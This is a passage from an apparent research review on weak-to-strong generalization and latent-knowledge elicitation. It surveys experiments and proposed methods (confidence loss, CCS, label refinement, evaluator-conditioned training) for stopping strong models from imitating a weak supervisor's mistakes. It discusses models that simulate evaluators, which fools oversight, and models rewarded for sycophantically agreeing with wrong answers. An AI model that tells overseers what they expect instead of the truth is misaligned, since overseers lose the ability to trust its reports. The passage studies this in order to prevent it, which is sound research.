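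The researchers then replaced the supervisors' labels with correct ones, but flipped some at random to match the supervisors' error rate. Students trained on these labels were much more accurate than the labels themselves. The same representation therefore allowed a considerably better head than the supervisor's, but training on the supervisor's labels had not produced it.

They also combined random and systematic error by adding random noise to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 entries. The student recovered roughly the accuracy that this supervisor had before the noise. It filtered out the random errors and kept the systematic ones, as the distinction between filtered and transmitted error implies. *Residual-as-Teacher* (2026) makes the same distinction for student-teacher training in general.

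These heads were linear and the supervisor's features came from the student itself. The experiment confirms that the mechanism works on a real model's representation, but it can't show how often a separately trained supervisor's errors lie in the student's span.

### Truth became easier to decode

Finetuning the whole network can also change what information a linear head can extract. Burns and colleagues compared the following procedures on a subset of their language tasks.

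| Labels used to finetune the network | Labels used to train a new linear head | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | Correct | 72% |
| Weak | Correct | 78% |
| Correct | No new head | 82% |

Finetuning on weak labels made the truth easier to decode from the last layer, even though some of those labels were wrong. This finetuning closed 60% of the gap between a head on the original network and full finetuning on correct labels. *Explanation, Debate, Align* also reports that correct answers became easier to separate linearly after training on weak labels.

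The 78% figure was noticeably higher than the accuracy of the weakly finetuned model's answers. The model computes those answers from the same last layer, using output weights trained on the weak labels. So although weak training had improved that layer's representation, the layer still contained a direction closer to the truth than the one the model used to answer.

This result is encouraging for anyone who has some clean labels, because training only a new head on them might recover part of what weak training missed. The clean labels are still needed, since the new head learned its direction from correct answers. The experiment didn't test whether finetuning made the supervisor's mistakes easier to decode. If finetuning did, a new head trained on weak labels could have copied those mistakes more closely than before.

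The theorems about fixed representations do not cover this effect, because finetuning changed the span itself.

### When supervisor and student think alike

Later work looked for ways to predict which students would improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) compared each supervisor's answers with the answers the student gave before weak-to-strong training. The study paired each of four supervisors (1 to 3 billion parameters) with each of three students (7 to 9 billion) and tested the 12 pairs on 15 of the language tasks from the original experiments.

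Two accurate models agree on many questions just because both are usually right, so the comparison needs a correction for chance. If both models are right 90% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, they agree on 82% of yes-or-no questions. Goel and colleagues measure how far agreement exceeds this level:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two models agree on 91% of the questions, the similarity is 0.09/0.18 = 0.5. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to each answer.

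The more similar the two models were at the start, the less the student improved, with a correlation of −0.85. Part of this correlation arises because Goel and colleagues measured improvement from the student's own starting accuracy, and a student that starts out guessing has low similarity to any supervisor and a lot of room to improve. After they controlled for the difference in accuracy between the two models, the correlation weakened to −0.35 but was still statistically significant.

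They also trained a version of each student on correct labels to measure its capability. On questions that this version got right and the supervisor got wrong, the student trained on the supervisor's labels was right 71.9% of the time. Since these are yes-or-no questions, it repeated the supervisor's mistake on the other 28.1%. This may understate the copying in ordinary training, because the students were trained with a confidence loss, which rewards confidence in their own answers.

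Students trained on weak labels also learned things that students trained on correct labels did not. They correctly answered 42.2% of the questions that the supervisor got right and the students trained on correct labels got wrong. Goel and colleagues conclude that supervisors both pass on their own knowledge and draw out what the student already represents. The accuracy of a student trained on correct labels, which is usually treated as the ceiling, is therefore not a true upper limit.

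| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Weak supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student trained on weak labels | 82.5% |
| Student trained on correct labels | 86.3% |
| All the questions that either the supervisor or the student trained on correct labels got right | 89.2% |

From these averages, the PGR is about 0.46, or about 0.33 if the last row is the ceiling.

Goel and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation doesn't establish that similarity causes smaller improvements. Their measure also provides little evidence about whether a student can simulate its supervisor, because it compares only the answers that the two models give by default. A student could disagree with its supervisor on many questions and still accurately represent what the supervisor would say. In the code example, the measure would rate a student that correctly rejected tidy but broken programs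 as dissimilar to the reviewer, even if the student's representation contained everything needed to copy the reviewer.

Similarity does capture mistakes that the two models already share, which weak labels would reinforce. These shared mistakes may become more common as models improve. Across 130 language models, Goel and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when different developers had built them.

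### Supervisors with systematic group errors

The supervisors in these experiments made whatever mistakes small models happen to make. Liu and colleagues instead used supervisors with a known kind of systematic error. In Waterbirds, one of their four image datasets, 95% of the original training pictures show waterbirds against water or landbirds against land. A supervisor trained on these pictures can learn to judge the bird partly by its background. Another dataset links age with gender in photographs of faces, and the other two link objects or animals with backgrounds.

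With the supervisors described earlier, students gained less as their own pictures became more balanced. But balanced pictures helped the student when Liu and colleagues trained the supervisor on balanced pictures too.

Three of the datasets have a clearly defined worst group, such as birds against an unusual background. When the students' and supervisors' pictures were equally unbalanced, the students did better than their supervisors on these groups too, so they corrected some of their supervisors' systematic mistakes.

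But these results are for accuracy, and a drop in accuracy doesn't show how many of the student's mistakes it copied from the supervisor.

### Students that know their supervisor

Burns and colleagues warn that their results may be too optimistic because of what they call imitation saliency. Their students had not been pretrained to predict the small models that supervised them, and may have lacked salient features for doing so. Burns and colleagues expect future models to be good at predicting people, so a human supervisor's mistakes could be much easier to copy than a small model's. The finding that larger students copy less might therefore not hold for human supervisors.

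In an extreme test, every prompt included a sentence giving the supervisor's verdict, such as "I think this is correct," and asked for the student's opinion. The student could imitate its supervisor perfectly by repeating the verdict. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002, and with the confidence loss it fell from about 0.8 to 0.046. The students had the same pretrained knowledge of the tasks as before, but almost none of it improved their answers.

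Writing the verdict in the prompt makes imitation easier than it would be in practice. A student that knows its supervisor only from pretraining must infer the supervisor's answer from the question. *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that this can be hard to learn. It describes training Llama, Phi and Qwen models to solve problems as a person with a particular misconception would. Without the intermediate steps of the mistaken reasoning, the models reproduced the misconceptions less than 30% of the time, even after as many as 1,600 examples.

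Weak labels usually don't include such steps either, so a student might have similar difficulty learning a supervisor's misconceptions. However, copying a yes-or-no verdict is easier than reproducing a whole wrong solution, because the student only has to predict when the supervisor will be wrong. The same paper found that a model could learn ten misconceptions at once, with the steps included, without getting worse at solving problems correctly. This fits the evidence from Alice and Bob that one network can hold both correct answers and someone else's mistakes.

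No published experiment appears to have directly tested the zero-gain construction in a student that learned to predict its own supervisor during pretraining. Wen and colleagues used newer students in 2026, but they reported the share of the gap recovered, not which of the supervisor's mistakes the students repeated. The closest tests are still the 2023 experiments with nested features and with verdicts in the prompt, and the gain almost disappeared in both.

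## Which methods try to select the truth without labels for the hard cases?

Several proposed methods aim to stop a student from copying a supervisor it can represent, without labels for the questions the supervisor gets wrong. Copying the supervisor fits the weak labels better than answering truthfully does, so each method needs another criterion that favours the truth. Whether the method works depends on whether a supervisor-simulating direction also meets that criterion.

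### Rewarding confidence

The OpenAI group that ran the 2023 experiments tried changing what the student trains towards. Instead of the supervisor's probability alone, the target for each question becomes a mixture:

target = (1 − α) × supervisor's probability + α × student's own answer

The added term, which the group called an auxiliary confidence loss, counts the student's own answer as 0 or 1, with the cutoff set so that half of the answers in each batch count as 1. Over the first fifth of training, the term's weight α rises from zero to 0.75 for the largest students and to 0.5 for the others.

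Suppose the supervisor gives a 90% probability that a tidy but broken program works, and α is 0.75. If the student leans towards "broken", the target probability for "works" is 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225, so training strengthens the student's correct answer. If it leans towards "works", the target is 0.225 + 0.75 = 0.975, so training strengthens the mistake. The method therefore assumes that by the time α is large, the student leans towards the truth on most of the questions the supervisor gets wrong.

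This often seems to have been the case on the language tasks. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median PGR rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. Students copied fewer mistakes, and in a few settings they matched the true answers more often than they matched the supervisor's labels, which they had trained on. Training for too long also did less harm. But the method did slightly worse than ordinary training for smaller students, and it didn't help much when student and supervisor were close in size. The cutoff also assumes that half of the answers are "yes", which was true of these datasets by design.

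Even with the confidence loss, the student fits best by imitating the supervisor. For the tidy program above, the lowest cross-entropy it can reach is 0.12 if it agrees with the supervisor and 0.53 if it doesn't. The extra term adds a second point where training can settle, but the student has to reach it before learning to imitate. If the simulating direction is more salient, the student favors the supervisor's answers from the start and then becomes more confident in them. This may be why the confidence loss recovered so little when the supervisor's verdict was in the prompt.

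### Limiting what the weak labels can prove

Abram Demski has suggested a Bayesian way to keep a learner from favoring imitation of its supervisor as labels accumulate. An ordinary Bayesian update treats an observation as certain and rules out every hypothesis that contradicts it. Demski instead treats the labels as virtual evidence, which only shifts the odds. For example, doubling odds of 2:1 raises a probability from 2/3 to 4/5. Enough weak updates still add up to a strong one, so this change would only delay imitation. Demski therefore also limits the total evidence that the weak labels can provide, which makes each new label count for less.

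Suppose a student starts with odds of 100:1 in favour of the truth over the simulator, and each of the supervisor's mistakes halves those odds. After seven mistakes, the odds favour the simulator. Now suppose the first mistake still halves the odds, but each later mistake shifts the log-odds half as much as the one before. Then any number of mistakes reduces the odds by less than a factor of four, so they stay above 25:1.

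The student must initially favour the truth over the simulator by more than the labels can undo within the limit. If it initially favours the simulator, perhaps because the simulator is simpler, weak labels can only strengthen that preference. A tight limit also restricts what the student can learn, since evidence that changes the odds by at most a factor of four can't pick out the right task from a thousand equally plausible ones. The limit's effect resembles that of a ridge penalty that stays fixed relative to the average error as labels accumulate. Demski proposes this as a formal target for training, but gives no worked-out algorithm or experiments.

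### Looking for consistent answers

A developer could also ignore the weak labels and search for a direction that behaves as the truth must. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, use the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. Their method, contrast-consistent search or CCS, writes each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and records the model's representation of each version. It subtracts the average "Yes" representation from the first group and the average "No" representation from the second, so that the final word itself gives less away. A linear head followed by a sigmoid then turns each representation into a probability of being true, p⁺ for the "Yes" version and p⁻ for the "No" version. Training minimises the average of

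[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second term adds a loss of 0.25 per question for a probe that answers 0.5 to everything, which would otherwise have zero loss. A probe that gives 1 to one version and 0 to the other has zero loss on both terms.

CCS assumes that few other features of a language model are consistent in this way. Across ten datasets and five models, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after correcting for their bias towards one answer. Probes trained on correct labels reached 83.7%. A prompt containing wrongly answered questions lowered the accuracy of one model's answers (UnifiedQA) from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed above 82%. CCS doesn't identify which of its two outputs means "true", so the researchers scored it using whichever reading was more accurate. A developer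 could find the correct reading with a few clean labels.

But a supervisor's opinions are usually consistent too. A reviewer who believes that a tidy but broken program works also rejects the claim that it doesn't, so a probe that simulates the reviewer outputs 1 for the first claim and 0 for the second, and has zero loss. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that for any yes-or-no feature of the questions, however arbitrary, some probe outputs that feature and has the lowest possible loss. The theorem doesn't guarantee that this probe is linear, but a linear probe that simulates the reviewer can get as close to zero loss as we like if the representation of each statement linearly encodes whether the reviewer would agree with it.

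Farquhar and colleagues then tested CCS in practice by adding either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about film reviews. In Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, the probes' accuracy on whether the review was positive fell to 50%, and many of them detected the added word instead. In another test, the prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies and gave her a randomly chosen opinion of the review. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

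A third test is closer to weak-to-strong learning, because the prompt described Alice's general position without giving a verdict on each example. On examples about companies, almost half of the CCS probes learned her opinion, and these probes differed from the rest only in their random starting weights.

The group also found that CCS makes similar predictions to principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the paired representations differ most. This suggests that salience mostly determines which direction CCS finds, although the consistency condition was meant to do so.

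Looking for consistency across a whole set of labels has the same weakness. The algorithm in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* searches for labels that are easy to predict from one another, but the labels of a supervisor with a systematic bias are also easy to predict from one another.

Hard questions might help to separate the two directions. When people know they don't know the answer, a human simulator should output about 50%, while a truth direction in a more knowledgeable model should give a confident output. A developer can choose questions on which people have no opinion, to avoid cases where people are confident but wrong, as with the faked footage in the SmartVault.

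A direction may give confident answers while tracking something other than truth. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) applied several methods to a mixture of maths solutions and political value judgements. Methods without labels for these questions were about as confident on the politics as on the maths, or more confident. One prompting method marked every politically liberal answer as correct.

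### Requiring similar answers in similar situations

Continuity is another property that might distinguish the truth. The Alignment Research Center awarded a prize for this idea, which it illustrates with a robber who steals a diamond and hides the theft by raising a screen in front of the camera. The screen shows the diamond still in place. It goes up faster on each attempt, and on the tenth it rises between two frames, so the camera never records it moving. Little has changed in the room since the ninth attempt, so a direct translator gives almost the same answers, whereas a human simulator abruptly switches from "stolen" to "safe". Training could therefore penalise reporters whose answers change a lot when the predictor's internal state changes only a little.

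In the counterexample, the predictor describes the world in sentences. Inserting the word "not" barely changes this description but reverses its meaning, so an honest reporter has to change its answer abruptly. A human simulator could therefore be smoother than the honest reporter.

For a linear head, penalising abrupt changes amounts to penalising large weights, because the most its output can change for a given change in the representation is proportional to the length of its weight vector. The penalty therefore favours the more salient feature, as with the minimum-norm head.

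The OpenAI group tried a related idea with full language models. They rewarded students for giving the same answer to a question and a rephrased version of it, but saw no improvement on the datasets they tested.

### Training on easy questions

If people can answer some questions reliably, a developer can train on those alone. The truth and the simulator both fit these labels, so which one the model learns depends on salience and the starting weights.

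Correct labels on easy questions may not teach a model much about hard ones. The OpenAI group trained models on the best moves for easy chess puzzles and tested them on harder ones. Accuracy often improved on puzzles somewhat harder than those in training, but on the hardest, rated 2,000 or more, the models did about as well as before training, or slightly worse.

Canavan and colleagues looked at what happens when the hard questions contain a feature more salient than the truth. They trained a probe on simple statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a school maths problem. They also tested CCS, PCA and several prompting methods, mostly on Llama 3.1 8B. In some versions, they changed one of the two solutions at random. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* reports these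 effects:

| Change to one of the two solutions | Effect on the accuracy of most methods |
|---|---|
| A character agrees with it | Fell by more than 10 points |
| Extra punctuation | Changed by less than 5 points |
| A different grammatical tense | Changed by less than 2 points |

The character's agreement did the most damage, and of the three changes it is the most like a supervisor's verdict.

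The failures were larger on more natural datasets. One contains public political statements labelled for both accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked about accuracy, nearly every method's predictions matched political leaning better than accuracy. The exceptions were ensembles that combined many PCA directions, but they had the same problem on another dataset. There, the prompt asked whether comments were sexually explicit, and most methods' predictions matched toxicity at least as well.

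The combined methods train a probe to be correct on easy questions and consistent on hard ones. A human simulator also meets both conditions. These methods sometimes did better than the others, but not reliably.

Easy questions were useful in a different test, in which probes had to detect malicious computer commands after training on data that was at least 99% safe. In Llama 3.1 70B, a probe trained only on comparisons between numbers ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one 87% of the time, while no other method without labels for the task exceeded 75%. The same approach reached only 67% in the 8-billion-parameter model.

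The study didn't include the confidence loss or any other weak-to-strong method. Its warning about silent failure applies to those methods too, because a developer without correct answers to the hard questions may not notice that a method has found the wrong feature.

### Asking the strong model to rewrite the labels

In label refinement, the strong model improves the weak labels before training on them. Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024), in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, have the strong model answer new questions with some of the supervisor's answers in its prompt, then finetune it on the results. In one experiment, the supervisor was Falcon 7B, instructed to talk like a pirate. It named John Wayne as the actor who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*. Given other pirate answers from Falcon, the strong model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, kept the style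 but correctly named Paul Newman.

The theory treats the strong model as a mixture of concepts, such as personas. Concept k answers question x with the weighted sum β_k·x plus some noise, and has a starting weight α_k. After seeing the supervisor's answers y′ to several questions, the model gives concept k a new weight proportional to

α_k exp(−Σ(y′ − β_k·x)²)

where the sum runs over the examples in the prompt. As examples accumulate, the concept whose answers are closest to the supervisor's takes over. Somerstep and colleagues prove that this is the right concept if the concepts' weight vectors are at right angles to one another and the supervisor's own weights overlap only with the right one.

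These assumptions rule out a concept that simulates the supervisor. If one of the strong model's concepts represented a pirate who makes Falcon's mistakes, that concept would match the examples best, and more examples would make the model more certain of it. UnifiedQA's accuracy dropped after it was shown wrong answers, so a model can pick up errors from a prompt, although most of the models in that experiment resisted.

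Refinement taught the pirate persona well. The table shows GPT-4o's scores, out of 10, for GPT-4o-mini supervised by Gemma 2B. The questions came from a short version of TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions.

| Method | Content | Pirate style |
|---|---|---|
| Label refinement | 7.07 | 7.70 |
| Weak labels passed on through GPT-3.5-Turbo | 5.29 | 8.47 |
| Stand-in for the confidence loss | 6.45 | 5.65 |

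The stand-in paired each weak answer with one from the strong model, because the researchers couldn't change the loss that OpenAI's models train on. Training on refined labels improved GPT-3.5-Turbo on maths problems, while training on the original weak labels often made it worse than before training. GPT-4o-mini gained little from either set of labels.

The persona task suits this method because the supervisor only has to convey a style, and the strong model already has the facts. A code reviewer's verdicts are harder to separate into a part worth learning and a part to ignore.

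*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* proves that both refined labels and students trained directly on weak labels generally remain biased. With a limited number of examples in the prompt, the strong model sometimes infers the wrong concept. If 10% of the refined labels come from the wrong concept, a student trained on them learns a mixture that is 10% wrong, however many labels it sees.

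The paper also describes a procedure that does converge to the right answer under its assumptions. The procedure estimates the separate concepts in the strong model's data and in the supervisor's, matches the two sets, and combines the strong model's version of each concept with the proportions found in the supervisor's data. It requires that different concepts produce distinguishable data and that each of the supervisor's concepts be closer to its true counterpart than to any other.

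In a small test, the researchers sorted GPT-4o-mini's answers into clusters, picked the cluster closest to the weak labels and finetuned the model on it. The model learned the pirate persona without becoming less accurate. A cluster of pirate answers with the supervisor's mistakes would have matched the weak labels even more closely. The researchers call the full procedure idealised and doubt that it would be practical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

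### Correcting one labelling process with another

Christiano has proposed collecting some labels that correct errors in the ordinary ones. The ordinary labels come from asking one person what happened. A more complex process uses extra cameras, several witnesses and help from AI systems to catch some of that person's mistakes. If the training data includes enough of these corrections, a student that simulates that person no longer fits the data.

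However, a student that simulates the complex process fits the training data perfectly, so something other than fit must make training favor honest answers. Christiano tries to use simplicity for this. In the earlier example, honest answers took 10,000 bits to specify and simulating one person took 1,000. Simulating the complex process might take 2,000, so honest answers would still take the most bits.

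Christiano proposes a way to offset the extra information needed to specify honest answering. The student learns two ways of answering, one honest and one that simulates the person, before it has learned in detail how people behave. Training then requires the two to agree on questions that the person gets right. They can agree only if people in the student's model of the world use language correctly, so a student that can answer honestly needs less additional information to describe people. This reduction could be as large as the 10,000 bits that honesty required.

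| The student's two ways of answering | Cost in bits | Bits saved | Net cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answers, and simulating the person | 11,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Honest answers, and simulating the complex process | 12,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Simulating the complex process in both | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |

This calculation favors an honest student by 1,000 bits, but Christiano calls its assumptions "somewhat-heroic". For example, a student that simulates the complex process in one way of answering and the person in the other would need about 2,000 bits, and it would win if the agreement between the two saved more than 1,000 bits.

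The Alignment Research Center objects that a student trained on better and better evaluators may learn to simulate an evaluator who is more careful than any in the training data but can still be fooled. Even so, better labels can reduce the harm, because a student that copies the complex labeling process at least avoids the mistakes that process catches.

Christiano also points out that a wrong label is dangerous only if the model can predict the mistake. Otherwise the mistake acts like random noise.

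### Describing the evaluator

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* instead puts a description of the evaluator in each prompt. The Alignment Research Center considered a similar scheme, in which each label comes with a number rating how careful the evaluator was. The student then has to reproduce each evaluator's mistakes, so it can't simulate one very careful evaluator throughout. But it could learn how the labels depend on the number, and that rule won't necessarily give true answers for a number that never occurred in training.

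The evidence so far comes from two small experiments. In the first, Llama 3.1 8B was trained on political answers written from four viewpoints, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, with the viewpoint described in each prompt. When then asked for an unbiased answer, the model gave even-handed responses 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% after training without the descriptions and 49.4% after training with them shuffled. The original model scored 82.0%, although it refused more often. The descriptions therefore prevented some of the damage from biased training but did not make the model more even-handed than it had been before.

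The second experiment rewarded Qwen2.5-7B for judging a user's answers to simple sums. When the user was wrong, the model earned 1 point for disagreeing and s points for agreeing, where s measured how easily the evaluator could be misled. Training used values of s from 0.5 to 1.5, and the test described an evaluator with s = 0. On average, the model accepted 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% without the descriptions. The method worked in six of nine training runs and failed in the other three.

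Disagreeing is the better choice whenever s is below 1, so the model did best by telling the truth in about half of its training range. At s = 0, it only had to continue doing so. Neither experiment tests whether a model can find answers that every evaluator in its training data would get wrong.

### What each method adds

Each of these methods adds one of three kinds of information: better labels, a preference among directions that the student can already represent, or a structural property that the truth must have.

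| What it adds | Method | A simulating direction still wins if |
|---|---|---|
| Better labels | Easy questions with correct labels | It agrees with the truth on easy questions and is more salient |
| Better labels | Corrections from a better labelling process | Simulating the better process is simpler than answering honestly |
| Better labels | Descriptions of the evaluator | The student learns how evaluators behave and extends that pattern |
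| A preference among directions | Confidence loss | The student leans towards the supervisor's answers early in training |
| A preference among directions | Bounded virtual evidence | The student doesn't favour the truth strongly enough at the start |
| A preference among directions | Label refinement and concept matching | One of the strong model's concepts includes the supervisor's mistakes |
| A structural property of truth | Contrast-consistent search | The supervisor's opinions are coherent and more salient |
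| A structural property of truth | Continuity | The truth changes abruptly in the model's representation |

A method that looks for coherence and also prefers salient directions won't necessarily find the truth, because a direction that simulates the supervisor can be both coherent and salient. But either criterion could produce a short list of candidate directions. If the truth direction is on that list, a few clean labels on questions where the candidates disagree could identify it.
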